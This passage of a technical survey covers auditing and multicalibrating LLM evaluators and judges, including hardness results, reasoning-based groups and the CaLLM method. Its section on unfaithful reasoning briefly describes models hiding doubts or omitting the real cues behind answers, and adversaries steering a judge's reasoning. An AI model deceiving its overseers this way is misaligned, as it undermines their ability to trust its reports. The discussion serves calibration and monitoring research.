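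If the annotator's error rates are known, the auditor can replace each label A with (A − 0.2)/0.7, which has the right average. The corrected labels are noisier, so the audit needs roughly twice as many. Hanada and Futami also show how to estimate unknown error rates from two annotators who label the same cases, by comparing low-scored with high-scored responses. The annotators must err independently, and their error rates must not vary with the score. If both annotators prefer longer responses, they tend to make the same mistakes, so their errors are not independent. The auditor then needs a different source of labels, such as experts who check the content.

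Many preference questions have no true answer. For these, the auditor can define Y as the choice of a randomly selected person, so disagreement is part of what the evaluator should predict. The auditor must then state in the certificate which people they selected from.

### Reusing the audit labels

The 5% failure chance holds only if the evaluator, groups and bands do not depend on the audit labels. If a developer corrects an evaluator with those labels and then tests it on the same labels, the corrected cells will show small errors even where the correction fitted noise. Noarov and Roth split the labels into three independent parts for the steps of their learning algorithm, and an audit of the result would need a fourth independent part.

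An auditor can test several versions on the same labels, but the number of labels needed depends on what the developer learns between tests. For 20 versions fixed in advance, the union bound covers 200,000 cells, and the number of labels needed rises from 10,300 to about 12,700. The same number is enough if the auditor says only "fail" until a version passes, because the developer learns only that the earlier versions failed and could have planned all 20 versions in advance.

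If the auditor names the worst cell after each failure, each reply can take 10,000 values. The last version could then result from any of 10⁷⁶ sequences of replies, and a union bound over all of them requires about 150,000 labels. If the auditor hands over the labels, the bound gives no protection, because the developer could build an evaluator that memorizes them.

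## Why searching all groups is computationally hard

An auditor may have enough labels to estimate the error of every group in a family and still not know which group has the largest error. Finding that group requires searching the family, and as families get richer, the search time grows much faster than the number of labels needed.

### Short lists and rich classes

A short list of groups is easy to search. The auditor computes one average per group and band, so the time grows in proportion to the number of groups. A laptop can check the 9,000 combinations of language, subject, length and model family in seconds.

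Suppose instead that the auditor describes each response by 50 yes-or-no attributes, such as whether it contains code or cites a source. A group can require each attribute to be present or absent, or ignore it, which gives 3^50, or about 7 × 10²³ groups. By the formula in the previous section, about 49,000 labels are enough to estimate the error of every group in ten confidence bands to within 0.05. But a computer that checked a billion groups per second would need 23 million years to check them all. Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2018) make the same point in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* about combinations of attributes such as race and gender. They note that the number of groups is a much bigger problem for computation than for statistics. Allowing at most four attributes per group would leave about 3.8 million groups, which a computer can easily check.

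Other classes contain too many groups to list. A language model can turn a response into an embedding, which is a list of numbers that represents the text. A halfspace is the group of all responses for which some weighted sum of these numbers exceeds a threshold. One halfspace might roughly pick out flattering answers and another might pick out legal answers, even if nobody has named either group. If the embedding had only two numbers, straight lines could divide 10,000 responses in about 100 million ways. With ten numbers there are more than 10³³ ways, and real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers. The class of all small circuits is even richer, because it contains every group that a short enough computation can pick out.

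### Finding a violated group is a learning problem

An auditor can avoid checking groups one by one by treating the search as a prediction problem and giving it to a weak agnostic learner. Each group is represented by a rule c that equals +1 inside the group and −1 outside it, and these rules form a class. Each case X has a label z between −1 and 1, and the correlation of c with the labels is the average of c(X)z. The learner has two thresholds, ρ and a smaller τ. If some rule in the class has a correlation above ρ, the learner returns a function h, with values between −1 and 1, whose correlation is above τ. The learner is "agnostic" because no rule in the class has to fit the labels well, and "weak" because τ may be far below ρ. The function h doesn't have to belong to the class.

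Hébert-Johnson and colleagues use the evaluator's residuals as the labels. For each confidence band, the auditor

1. shifts the scores in the band so that their average residual is zero,
2. labels each case in the band with its residual and every other case with zero, and
3. runs the learner on these labels, then again with their signs reversed.

Because the residuals in the band average zero, a rule's correlation with them is twice the group's error in that band. For the judge with backward medical scores, the residual on a response scored 0.6 is +0.4 if people accept the response and −0.6 if they reject it. Among responses with that score, the residual averages +0.2 on medical prompts and −0.2 on the others, and each of these two sets makes up a quarter of all cases. The rule "medical" therefore has a correlation of 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.1, which is twice the medical group's error of 0.05.

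If the learner returns a suitable h, the auditor can lower the Brier score by moving each score in the band slightly in the direction h predicts, even if h matches no group in the family. If the learner returns nothing above τ, then no group has an error above ρ/2 in that band, unless the learner has failed, which has a small probability. Auditing ten bands takes twenty runs, regardless of the number of groups.

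The reverse also holds, so auditing can't avoid the learning problem. Suppose an evaluator scores every case 0.5 on any set of cases where half the labels are 1 and half are 0. Its residuals are the labels minus 0.5, so any group where it is wrong on average is a pattern that predicts the labels. A method that always found violated groups would therefore solve every such learning problem. Building a multicalibrated evaluator is no easier. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that if some rule in the class correlates with the labels, thresholding the scores of a multicalibrated predictor also gives a rule that correlates with them.

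That last argument fails for multiaccuracy, since a multiaccurate judge's scores can be useless for predicting labels. *Robust Learning with Optimal Error* (Blanc, 2026) shows that multiaccuracy is equivalent to a slightly weakened form of a different learning problem. In that problem, the labels follow a hidden rule in the class, except that a share η of them are false. The goal is to learn randomized verdicts that disagree with the hidden rule on only about a share η of cases. Blanc's algorithm for this is efficient if it can call a subroutine that finds the best-fitting rule in the class, but for many rich classes finding that rule is hard.

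### What theorists have proved

Kearns and colleagues studied yes-or-no decisions rather than probabilities. For a filter, one of their two criteria requires that it let through the same fraction of human-rejected responses in every group. To check this, the auditor takes the responses that people rejected and tries to predict the filter's decisions from the group attributes. If the attributes improve the predictions, the filter treats some group differently. Kearns and colleagues prove that finding such a group is equivalent to weak agnostic learning, up to a factor of about two in the size of the gap.

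Known results about learning therefore imply that, under standard assumptions in complexity theory, no polynomial-time algorithm (one whose running time is at most a fixed power of the input size) can always find these groups. This holds even for simple classes such as combinations of yes-or-no attributes and halfspaces. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues derive a similar limit for multicalibration from cryptographic assumptions. For some families, the time to learn a multicalibrated predictor must grow at least as fast as some fixed power of the number of groups, whereas the number of labels needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups.

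Gopalan, Hu and Rothblum (2024), in *On Computationally Efficient Multi-Class Calibration*, found that auditing can be hard even if the tests ignore the prompts and responses and use only the scores. Their predictors choose among k options, as a judge might by giving each of k responses a probability of being the one a person likes best. A halfspace test could then select the cases where the first ten responses have a total probability above 0.7. They also consider decision calibration for people who use the probabilities to choose between two actions. The predicted and real outcomes must match on average among the cases where such a person would take a given action.

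For decision calibration, the number of labels needed grows only polynomially with k. But under the assumption described below, no algorithm can find the errors in polynomial time, even if the calibration error is close to 1/3, or close to 2/3 for halfspaces. This holds even if the auditor may offer any function as evidence, including one outside the class, and that function's own error may be as small as 1/k¹⁰⁰. *Scalable Utility-Aware Multiclass Calibration* (2025) points out that measuring the worst error over an equally rich class must be at least as hard, because the evidence then has to come from the class itself.

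With only two options, one probability determines the other, so halfspaces become thresholds, which are easy to check. For a judge that compares two responses, the difficulty comes from groups defined by the prompts and responses.

In a random t-XOR puzzle, each clause states whether an odd or even number of some t variables are true. If the clauses are random and numerous, no setting of the variables satisfies many more than half of them. The assumption is that no polynomial-time algorithm can reliably tell such a collection from one where some setting satisfies clearly more than half. Daniely showed in 2016 that, under this assumption, a halfspace may predict the labels with 99.5% accuracy even though no polynomial-time algorithm can find any function that noticeably beats a coin toss. In the worst case, a judge that scores every response 0.5 could therefore be badly wrong on almost all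 of them without any efficient auditor being able to detect it, even though a single halfspace of the embedding would reveal the error.

Nobody has proved the t-XOR assumption, so Daniely's result and the hardness results for decision calibration and halfspace tests all depend on a conjecture.

Gopalan and colleagues also showed that the audit is easier if the tests use gradual transitions instead of sharp thresholds, so that scores just above and just below a cutoff count almost equally. The running time is then k^O(1/α) for a tolerance of α, which is polynomial in k for any fixed tolerance, though the exponent grows as the tolerance shrinks. Under similar assumptions, no algorithm for these tests can run in time polynomial in both k and 1/α.

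### What a heuristic search can establish

These worst-case theorems show that every efficient algorithm fails on some distribution of cases, but human preferences may be much easier to search than a distribution built from XOR puzzles. Kearns and colleagues stress that their equivalence holds for each distribution separately, so a method that learns well on an evaluator's data will also audit that evaluator well. In an experiment on the Communities and Crime dataset, they used simple regression to search for groups with unequal false positive rates among those defined by halfspaces of 18 protected attributes. Training against this search produced useful classifiers with roughly equal false positive rates across groups, although regression might have missed a group whose rate differed.

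Every heuristic can miss some groups. Boosted trees, which MCGrad uses, build groups one split at a time and usually choose the split that reduces the error most. The judge described earlier scores everything 0.7, although people prefer long answers to medical questions and short answers to others. Its average residual is zero on medical prompts and also on long answers, so neither split helps by itself. A tree may therefore never isolate long answers to medical questions, where the error is 0.2. The auditor could add this combination as a feature, but would have to think of it first.

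An auditor could also have a language model read a sample of the evaluator's mistakes and propose groups in words. It might suggest "answers that apologize before refusing", which a standard list of attributes is unlikely to include. For 200 proposed groups and ten bands, only about 9,000 fresh labels are enough to estimate each error to within 0.05. But nobody can predict which patterns the model would miss.

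Running a weak learner many times does not reliably solve this problem. Boosting can combine many weakly correlated functions into a better one, but only if the learner detects the pattern at all. Casacuberta, Gopalan and colleagues prove that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a learner that detects only patterns above a certain correlation cannot in general be converted into one that detects weaker patterns.

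A violation is convincing whether the auditor found the group through a hunch, a boosted tree or an algorithm with a guarantee. Anyone can check it by collecting about 400 fresh labels from the group and seeing whether the average residual is far from zero.

The labels have to be fresh, and the group's definition must not use them. Otherwise, as Kearns and colleagues note, one could accuse any imperfect classifier of being unfair to the set of cases it got wrong. In an example from Hébert-Johnson and colleagues, a forecaster predicts an 80% chance of rain for each of ten days, and it rains on eight of them. The forecast was too high for the two dry days, but nobody could have picked those days out beforehand.

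A failed search is much weaker evidence than a successful one. Finding nothing limits the errors that can exist if the auditor has checked every group on a list, or used a learner with a proven guarantee for the class. A failed heuristic search shows only that one program found nothing with the features, labels and computing time it had, and another program might still find a violated group.

A certificate based on a heuristic search can therefore bound the errors of only those groups that the auditor tested on fresh labels, including any that the search proposed. For other groups, it can only describe the search by listing the program and its settings, the features, the number of labels, the computing time and the largest error found. For example, an auditor can claim that boosted trees found no error above 0.06 using a given set of 40 features, but not that no group definable from those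 features has an error above 0.06.

The first claim is more informative if the auditor has measured which errors the search can detect. For example, the auditor can raise the scores in a randomly chosen group by 0.1, run the search on the altered scores, and repeat this for a hundred groups. A search that finds 95 of these planted errors is good at finding errors of that size and kind, but it may miss other kinds.

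### Errors that look random to the whole class

Even a complete search of the family can leave large errors, because the badly scored cases may look random to every test in it. Complexity theorists have studied such cases since Impagliazzo proved the hardcore lemma in 1995. *Universal Hardness From Masking Channels* (Gopalan, Prabhakaran and Tankala, 2026) presents the lemma as two possibilities, at least one of which must hold. The first is that a vote among a limited number of rules from the class correctly predicts all but a share δ of the labels. The second is that there is a hardcore set, containing at least a share 2δ of the cases, on which no rule in the class does noticeably better than random guessing. For example, if every such vote gets more than 5% of the labels wrong, the hardcore set contains at least 10% of the cases. No larger set can be guaranteed, since guessing on 10% of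 the cases and being right on the rest gives an error rate of 5%.

Hardness can also be measured by how much noise must be added to the labels before no rule in the class can predict them noticeably better than chance. Replacing every label outside the hardcore set with a coin toss is enough. If the hardcore set is 10% of the data, this changes 45% of the labels on average. If one rule in the class predicted every label, we would have to replace them all with coin tosses, which changes 50% on average and leaves no information. The less noise is needed, the harder the original labels are to predict.

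The sets that Casacuberta, Dwork and Vadhan find at each score that a multicalibrated evaluator gives often are also hardcore sets, and their proof does not assume that the labels are hard to predict. In the earlier example with fixed labels, the set contains 40% of the cases scored 0.8. People accept half of the responses in this set, so the score of 0.8 is too high by 0.3 on average. They accept all the responses in the other 60%, so 0.8 is too low by 0.2 there. The multicalibration certificate is still correct because no group in the family separates the two parts well enough to reveal these errors.

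Someone who knows the pattern behind the labels could separate them. A pharmacist might recognize the medical answers that recommend a withdrawn drug, while the auditor's features cover only topic and length. Someone who deliberately introduced a pattern of errors could also identify those errors. To the auditor, they look like ordinary disagreement among people.

An audit can miss an error because the search fails to find a group in the family that captures it, or because the family contains no such group. More computing time can help only with the first problem. The second requires new features or a richer family of groups, which usually makes the search harder.

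An auditor can, however, estimate how much error remains by asking two randomly chosen people whether they accept each response. If every response scored 0.8 really has an 80% chance of acceptance, the two people agree on 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the responses. If the true probabilities vary around 0.8, agreement rises by twice their variance. Agreement on 80% of the responses would imply a variance of 0.06, so the true probabilities would typically differ from 0.8 by about 0.24, but the auditor would not know which responses had the large errors.

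## Predicting whether a language model's answer is correct or safe

An auditor can only search for errors along features in the data. Datasets about people come with columns such as age and country, but a prompt and its response are just text, so someone has to construct the groups first. Researchers first tried this on a simple kind of evaluator that predicts whether an answer is correct. The label is 1 for a correct answer and usually comes from an answer key, so it is much cheaper to collect than a human preference label. The model that wrote the answer is often also the evaluator.

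### Turning text into groups

A group's definition must not use the labels, and the evaluator's errors should differ inside and outside the group for a correction to help.

Detommaso, Bertran and colleagues (2024), in *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs*, proposed two ways to construct such groups. One is to cluster prompts by their embeddings. A text encoder embeds each prompt, a second program compresses the embedding to 20 numbers, and a statistical model sorts the compressed embeddings into clusters. This method doesn't require anyone to name the groups in advance, but someone has to read the prompts in a cluster to find out what it contains.

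Clusters of questions can match familiar subjects quite well. In *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models*, Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026) built 39 clusters from MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice questions on school and professional subjects. One cluster held 62 of the 63 high-school chemistry and 28 of the 31 college chemistry questions in the test set. The clusters overlapped, with 37.7% of questions belonging to more than one.

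The other way to construct groups is to ask a language model yes-or-no questions about each case, such as whether the prompt requires high-school knowledge or is ambiguous. These groups are easy to understand and extend, but every new response needs an extra model call, and the groups depend on which model answers the questions. In their own experiments, Detommaso and colleagues instead had the model choose from a list of categories. Fedorova and colleagues ask yes-or-no questions about the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before its answer. One of their groups contains all answers whose reasoning expresses uncertainty.

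Groups are easier to handle if they don't overlap. In *QA-Calibration of Language Model Confidence Scores*, Manggala, Mastakouri and colleagues (2024) repeatedly split the embedding space in two, so that each question and answer falls into exactly one cell. They then calibrate each cell separately, so correcting one can't undo the correction to another. Calibration within cells improved by around 10 to 40% on five benchmarks. However, each label helps calibrate only one cell, and the guarantee doesn't extend to groups that cut across cells. Languages also divide prompts into groups that don't overlap. In their work on multilingual confidence, Zhou and colleagues make the correction inside the model by choosing which layers to read the confidence from for each language.

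### The first tests on question answering

Detommaso and colleagues were the first to apply multicalibration to the confidence scores of language models. They used four models, the largest with 13 billion parameters, and six question-answering datasets. To get an initial score, they asked the model whether an answer was correct and compared the probabilities it assigned to "True" and "False". They fitted a correction to these scores on 80% of the labeled questions and tested it on the rest.

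The original patching algorithm tended to overfit, so they changed it in three ways.

1. A patch covers all scores above or below some value instead of a narrow band. An evaluator with no average error on any of these wide ranges has none in the narrow bands either, since each band is the difference between two ranges.
2. Because a wide range contains many different scores, the patch can stretch or compress them as well as shift them.
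3. The algorithm stops when the Brier score on held-out cases no longer falls, or when the next patch would cover too few cases.

The wide ranges account for most of the improvement. Alone, they lowered the Brier score on MMLU from 0.252 to 0.227, and all the changes together lowered it to 0.225. Stretching without the wide ranges raised it to 0.260.

The next table gives Brier scores averaged over the four models, with clusters as groups. Linear scaling applies the same stretch and shift to all scores, regardless of group.

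| Dataset | Uncorrected | Linear scaling | Original patching | Modified patching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigBench | 0.324 | 0.246 | 0.259 | 0.242 |
| MMLU | 0.305 | 0.228 | 0.252 | 0.225 |
| OpenBookQA | 0.261 | 0.236 | 0.252 | 0.236 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.476 | 0.204 | 0.305 | 0.202 |
| MathQA | 0.377 | 0.173 | 0.190 | 0.173 |
| TriviaQA | 0.280 | 0.201 | 0.208 | 0.197 |

Correction helped a lot, but the groups contributed little. Linear scaling beat the original patching algorithm on every dataset, and the modified patching algorithm improved on linear scaling by at most about 0.004.

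The Brier score might miss improvements in particular topics, so Detommaso and colleagues also measured the squared calibration error within 16 MMLU topics. Averaged over the topics, this error was 0.091 before correction, 0.027 after linear scaling, which uses no groups, and 0.023 after modified patching with groups chosen by a language model. The square root of the error is roughly the typical gap between score and accuracy, which fell from about 30 percentage points to 16 with linear scaling and 15 with patching. The scores were probably wrong in the same direction on most topics, so a single correction worked almost as well as one that used groups.

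### Biographies and code

Groups mattered much more in *Multi-group Uncertainty Quantification for Long-form Text Generation*. Liu and Wu (2024) had two 7-billion-parameter models write biographies of 8,541 people, split the biographies into single claims, and predicted whether each claim was true. They defined 77 overlapping groups by the people's attributes in Wikidata, a public database, using single attributes and pairs.

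One initial score was the share of repeated biographies that contained the same claim. For Llama 2, Platt scaling reduced the typical gap on this score to about 1.5 points overall, but left a gap of about 24 points in the worst group. Adding group indicators to the same regression cut the worst gap to about 8 points, and patching cut it to about 12. The regression with group indicators guarantees only multiaccuracy, yet it had the smallest worst-group error for both models and all three initial scores. It also lowered the overall Brier score from 0.152 to 0.143. A language model decided which claims were true, so these results depend on the accuracy of its verdicts.

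Liu and Wu also tested a guarantee for whole biographies, in which a program deletes doubtful claims so that every remaining claim is true in a chosen share of biographies, such as 90%. Standard methods met the target overall but missed it within groups, in some cases by an average of ten percentage points. Methods that took the groups into account came closer. The improvement was smaller than for single claims, possibly because a biography with dozens of claims counts as only one case.

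For computer code, unit tests can supply the labels. In *Multicalibration for LLM-based Code Generation*, Campos, Kuschnereit and Ulges (2025) collected 171,420 solutions from three models and grouped them by programming language, length and complexity. Their initial score was the average probability the model gave to the words and symbols it wrote. They report the Brier skill score, the fractional reduction in Brier score compared with always predicting the average success rate. A negative value means the scores do worse than this constant guess.

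The original patching algorithm did worse than Platt scaling in seven of eight combinations of model and benchmark, and its skill score was negative in six. The modified version from 2024 beat Platt scaling in all eight, and so did linear regression on the group indicators. On McEval, a benchmark with 40 programming languages, the modified version raised the skill score from 0.16 to 0.32 for Qwen3 Coder and from 0.10 to 0.26 for GPT-OSS.

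Programming language was the most useful kind of group. For Qwen3 Coder on Rust, for example, the typical gap was about 75 points before correction, 50 after Platt scaling, and 19 with groups. On Python, the gap was 23 points after Platt scaling and 16 with groups. McEval has only about 43 problems per language, so noise may account for much of the remaining gap.

The largest skill score, 0.76 for GPT-OSS on LiveCodeBench, may be less impressive than it looks. When that model failed, it had usually produced no runnable code, so a group for very short outputs could identify many of these failures without measuring the quality of the code.

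Campos and colleagues also found that averaging over the whole output, including the model's reasoning, gave better scores than averaging over the code alone. The reasoning therefore seems to contain information about whether the answer is right.

### Groups that matter and groups that inform

Fedorova and colleagues use this information to define groups, which they include for either of two reasons. A group is externally important if someone needs accurate scores on it, whether or not it helps to predict errors. For example, a provider of medical advice needs accurate scores on medical questions. A group is internally important if including it can improve the evaluator's scores, even if nobody needs a separate guarantee for it. Answers whose reasoning contains a correction form such a group if the evaluator misjudges them.

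Suppose an auditor patches an evaluator on a set of topics and considers adding some reasoning groups. The reasoning groups are internally important if, at some step, the evaluator needs a larger correction on one of them than on any topic, or if the finished evaluator's errors on them still exceed the tolerance. Fedorova and colleagues prove that adding groups can lower the final Brier score only if those groups are internally important.

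The conditions don't guarantee an improvement. In one of their examples, three equally common kinds of answer are correct 100%, 0% and 60% of the time, and the evaluator scores them 0.2, 0.8 and 0.2. With one group that contains the first two kinds, patching changes the scores to 1, 0 and 0.2. If the auditor also includes the group of all answers before patching, the largest error is among the answers scored 0.2, because 80% of them are correct. The first patch therefore raises the first and third kinds to 0.8, the same score as the second. The algorithm then stops because the remaining errors are within the example's tolerance. The average squared distance from the true rates is 0.24, compared with 0.05 without the extra group.

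For their main experiment, Fedorova and colleagues wrote ten questions about the chain of thought. They ask, for example, whether the reasoning

- expresses uncertainty about the answer or a fact it needs,
- admits to guessing or a gap in knowledge,
- treats at least two different answers as plausible,
- retracts or revises an earlier claim,
- checks a key step by a second method, or
- ends with a firm answer while leaving its own doubts unresolved.

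A separate model, Gemma4-31B, answered the questions from the reasoning alone, without seeing the original question, the correct answer or the score.

In their computer-security example, the evaluator looked well calibrated on the test answers that it gave a confidence between 70% and 80% after correction by topic. Its average confidence in these answers was 76.1%, and 74.7% of them were correct. But when the reasoning had treated several answers as plausible, only 50.0% were correct, compared with 90.6% of the others, even though the average confidence was about 76% in both groups.

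The percentages imply 34 answers of the first kind and 53 of the second. With so few answers, the true accuracy of the first kind could easily be 35% or 65%. Fedorova and colleagues could also choose their example from 39 topics and ten questions, so the results on whole datasets are better evidence.

### Results for correctness and safety

In these experiments, Qwen3-8B wrote the answers and gave the initial scores. Besides MMLU, Fedorova and colleagues used the harder MMLU-Pro and two sets of short factual questions, TriviaQA and PopQA. The table gives Brier scores on test questions.

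| Groups used for correction | MMLU | MMLU-Pro | TriviaQA | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 0.233 | 0.359 | 0.294 | 0.382 |
| None (ordinary recalibration) | 0.137 | 0.184 | 0.209 | 0.148 |
| Topics | 0.127 | 0.163 | 0.185 | 0.114 |
| Reasoning | 0.113 | 0.141 | 0.164 | 0.125 |
| Topics and reasoning | 0.112 | 0.139 | 0.163 | 0.109 |

Adding the reasoning groups to the topics lowered the Brier score by 4.5% (PopQA) to 15.0% (MMLU-Pro). The modified patching algorithm from 2024 gave similar improvements.

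Part of the gain probably comes from using a stronger model. Qwen3-8B scored each answer without seeing the reasoning, whereas Gemma4-31B, which is about four times larger, read all of it. When Qwen3-8B answered the ten questions itself, the reduction on MMLU was about 5% instead of 11%, and with the smaller Qwen3-4B it was about 2%. The experiments did not test the obvious alternative, in which Gemma reads the reasoning and scores the answer directly, and its scores are then corrected by topic. Fedorova and colleagues prefer groups partly because they work with any initial score and keep the topics in the correction, but those advantages don't show that groups use the information better.

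An auditor can also get much of the improvement without a second model. Four measures, the length of the reasoning and how often it used hedging, contrasting and tentative phrases, gave about 60% of the improvement on every dataset except PopQA, where they gave about 20%.

Correcting for reasoning groups alone also improved calibration within topics. On MMLU, the squared calibration error in the worst topic fell from 0.061 after ordinary recalibration to 0.029, about the same as when the correction used topics (0.031). In many subjects, models are apparently wrong more often when they express doubt, so one correction helps across them. The benefit was only partial on PopQA, where the worst topic still had an error of 0.192, compared with 0.090 when the correction used topics.

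Small differences in the worst topic's error could be noise. A topic with 1% of the MMLU test questions contains about 41 of them, and if these are spread over ten bands, even a perfect evaluator would show an error of nearly 0.03 by chance. The experiment therefore can't show whether adding reasoning groups slightly helps or harms the topics a provider cares about.

The safety experiment is the closest to ordinary use of an LLM judge. BeaverTails is a collection of requests and responses that people labeled safe or unsafe. Qwen3-8B reasoned about whether each response was safe, so the groups here describe the judge's own reasoning. Grouping by topic alone lowered the Brier score from 0.166 to 0.107, and the ten general questions lowered it only to 0.106. Adding five questions about safety, such as whether the reasoning describes a concrete way the response could cause harm, lowered it to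 0.102.

But the error in the worst topic rose from 0.068 to 0.106. The standard errors are about 0.02, so the rise may be noise, but it should concern anyone who needs a guarantee on every topic. Additional patches can fit noise even on topics that remain in the correction, so certifying those topics requires fresh labels.

### When unfaithful reasoning does harm

A chain of thought may not describe how the model reached its answer. Fedorova and colleagues cite experiments in which misleading cues changed a model's answers, but its explanations never mentioned the cues. They argue that their method can still work when this happens, as long as the visible properties of the reasoning remain statistically related to the evaluator's errors.

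This is right for calibration, because the correction uses only how often answers in a group are correct, regardless of the reason. If a model hides its doubts by sounding unusually certain, asking whether an answer sounds unusually certain could still pick out the bad answers. If the reasoning contains no trace of an error, the groups won't reveal the error, but they won't make the scores much worse either.

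A correction can fail if the relationship it relies on changes after the auditor fits it. For the 87 computer-security answers, the reasoning groups would change the scores to about 0.50 for the 34 answers with several plausible candidates and 0.91 for the other 53. Suppose the developer then releases a version of the model that gets the same questions right but no longer writes out the alternatives. All 87 answers would now score 0.91, although only 75% are correct. These scores are 16 points too high, whereas the old score of 0.76, based on topics alone, would still be about right.

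This could happen with a new model version, or if a user asks the model to commit to one answer from the start. On BeaverTails, where the judge does the reasoning, someone could write a response that steers that reasoning. Detommaso and colleagues warn that their guarantees do not hold for adversarial prompts, and reasoning groups give an adversary one more thing to manipulate. The argument also assumes that nobody trains the model on the corrected scores, because that training would reward reasoning that merely looks reliable.

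Fedorova and colleagues tested how well corrections fitted on one dataset work on another, for all twelve ordered pairs of datasets. Corrections using both topics and reasoning always gave a better Brier score than those using topics alone, and those using reasoning alone did better still in eleven of the twelve pairs. For corrections fitted on MMLU and applied to PopQA, the Brier score was 0.468 with topics and 0.245 with reasoning.

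That is encouraging, but a correction fitted on PopQA itself reached 0.109. In the opposite direction, from PopQA to MMLU, the combined correction was worse than no correction (0.269 compared with 0.233). Qwen3-8B answered 83% of MMLU questions correctly but only 21% of PopQA questions, so a correction learned on PopQA lowers scores too much elsewhere.

These tests also kept Qwen3-8B as the model and Gemma4-31B as the reader. They show that the link between reasoning and errors partly holds on new questions, but not whether it holds for a model that reasons differently. The comparison of different readers doesn't show this either, because Fedorova and colleagues fitted a new correction for each reader.

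A provider can watch for some of these changes without labels. In the security example, 39% of the answers had reasoning with several plausible candidates. If that share dropped sharply after an update, the provider would know to check the correction. A stable share doesn't guarantee that the correction still works, because the model could express doubt just as often but about different questions, and only new labels would reveal that.

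## Correcting LLM judges of pairwise preference

When a judge compares two responses, the labels usually come from people instead of an answer key. Researchers have documented that judges tend to depart from people's choices by favoring the response in a particular position, the longer response, or responses from their own family of models. Most remedies target one bias at a time. *A CallM Judge Is a Better Judge* (October 2026) presents CaLLM, a method that treats all three as calibration errors on groups of comparisons and corrects them together.

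### Biases as groups of comparisons

A group has to be a yes-or-no property of a whole comparison. "The longer response" doesn't qualify, because nearly every comparison contains one. CaLLM therefore puts the two responses in a fixed order, labels them A and B, and defines the groups by how A compares with B. The groups for length are "A is longer", "A is shorter" and "both are the same length". For model family, they are "only A comes from the judge's family", "only B does", "both do" and "neither does".

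For length and family, A is the response the judge sees first. Suppose people choose the first response in 55% of comparisons where it is longer and 45% where it is shorter, while the judge predicts 70% and 30%. The average residual is −0.15 when the first response is longer and +0.15 when it is shorter. If the two groups are equally common, these errors cancel over the whole population.

Groups based on position require an ordering of the two responses other than the order in which they are shown, because "the first response is shown first" is true of every comparison. The developers call the response whose model's name comes earlier in the alphabet A, so the groups are "A is shown first" and "A is shown second". The ordering rule must not depend on the label or the score, so that correcting a score cannot move a comparison into another group.

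The scores and labels still refer to the response that the judge sees first. If a judge adds 0.1 to the first response's score in every comparison, its scores are 0.1 too high in both position groups, and ordinary recalibration could also detect this error. Using the groups can reveal additional error if the position effect is stronger for some orders of models than for others.

These definitions measure bias relative to people's choices, so a corrected judge keeps any preference for longer responses that its annotators share. It may also change its verdict when the order of the two responses is reversed, so an auditor who wants consistent verdicts has to test for that separately.

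### How CaLLM works

CaLLM corrects the scores of an existing judge in three steps.

1. Ask the judge, once per comparison, how likely it is that the first response is better.
2. Compute an embedding of each response, subtract one from the other, and compress the difference to between 4 and 32 numbers.
3. Give these numbers and the judge's score to MCGrad, the boosted-tree method described earlier, which learns corrections from labeled comparisons.

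Subtracting the embeddings cancels what the two responses share and leaves their differences, for example in length or style. It probably also removes much of the information about the prompt, so an error confined to medical questions may be harder to find. MCGrad receives no list of biases in this version, but in a second version the developers specify the groups by adding features for position, length and family.

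### Errors that the features miss

MCGrad corrects errors that it can find in its features. The paper's main theorem gives conditions under which this also protects a group that the features do not name. For one confidence band, it uses four quantities:

- λ is the typical size of the judge's error that the features cannot predict, where the error is the true probability minus the score.
- φ is the typical uncertainty about group membership that remains once the features are known.
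- χ limits the error that the features do predict but the correction has left in place.
- ψ is the gap between the group membership that the features predict and the function that the correction algorithm uses to approximate it.

If the band holds a share p of all cases, and the group's part of the band holds a share q, the average error in that part is at most

(ατ + p(λφ + χψ)) / q.

The term ατ is the error that approximate multicalibration allows on the approximating function. It is the tolerance α multiplied by a noise scale τ.

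The products come from splitting both the judge's error and the group membership into a part that the features predict and a remainder. The group's total error is the average of error times membership. A predictable part times a remainder averages zero, so only the product of the two predictable parts and the product of the two remainders are left. Each product is small if either of its factors is small. So features that do not reveal which response is longer can still be good enough if they predict the judge's errors.

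The product λφ cannot be dropped in general. Suppose the first response is longer in half of all comparisons, and people choose the first response in 70% of those comparisons and 30% of the rest. The judge always outputs 0.5, and the features are the same for every comparison. The judge is then calibrated overall, and the algorithm cannot use the features to find anything to correct. Here λ is 0.2 and φ is 0.5, so the bound is 0.2 × 0.5 / 0.5 = 0.2, which equals the judge's error in the group.

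Adding the group "the first response is longer" as a feature solves this problem, because φ and ψ are then both zero and the bound shrinks to ατ/q. In the example, the algorithm could now change the scores to 0.7 and 0.3. The bound is still weak for rare groups because it divides by q.

However, an auditor cannot use the theorem as a certificate, because the theorem assumes that the corrected scores are multicalibrated within α on functions of the features, and MCGrad does not guarantee any particular α. λ also depends on true probabilities that nobody observes.

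### When accuracy rises

A correction changes a judge's accuracy only where it moves a score across 1/2, which reverses the verdict. Suppose it reverses 10% of verdicts, and the corrected scores give the new verdicts an average 65% chance of being right. If those scores are calibrated, the new verdicts are right in 65% of these cases and the old ones were right in 35%, so accuracy rises by 0.1 × (0.65 − 0.35), or three percentage points.

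For approximate multicalibration, the paper proves that the gain in accuracy is at least

E[|2f*(X) − 1| · 1{verdict changes}] − 2α(τ↑ + τ↓),

where f* is the corrected score, and ατ↑ and ατ↓ are the errors allowed on verdicts that switch to the first response and to the second. The first term is 0.03 in the example. If each allowed error is 0.005 of all cases, the guaranteed gain is one point. If the two add up to more than 0.015, accuracy could fall. The theorem requires multicalibration on two particular groups, the cases that the original judge scored below 1/2 and the rest.

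### Results on five datasets

The developers used Muse-Glimmer-30B, an open-weight model from Meta, both as the judge and to compute the embeddings. Three of their five datasets are large. PKU compares answers to safety-related prompts, while ArenaExpl and PPE contain chatbot users' votes on responses to their own prompts. The other two are RewardBench, where people verified which answer is correct, and MTBench, which has expert votes on 80 questions. In each round, the developers fitted the correction on four fifths of the data and tested it on the rest, keeping all comparisons with the same prompt in the same part.

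They measured bias with the multicalibration error statistic, expressed as a percentage of the share of labels that are 1. That share is about half, so an error of 10% is roughly five percentage points. The table gives the errors for length.

| Dataset | Comparisons | Raw judge | Temperature scaling | CaLLM | CaLLM with named groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
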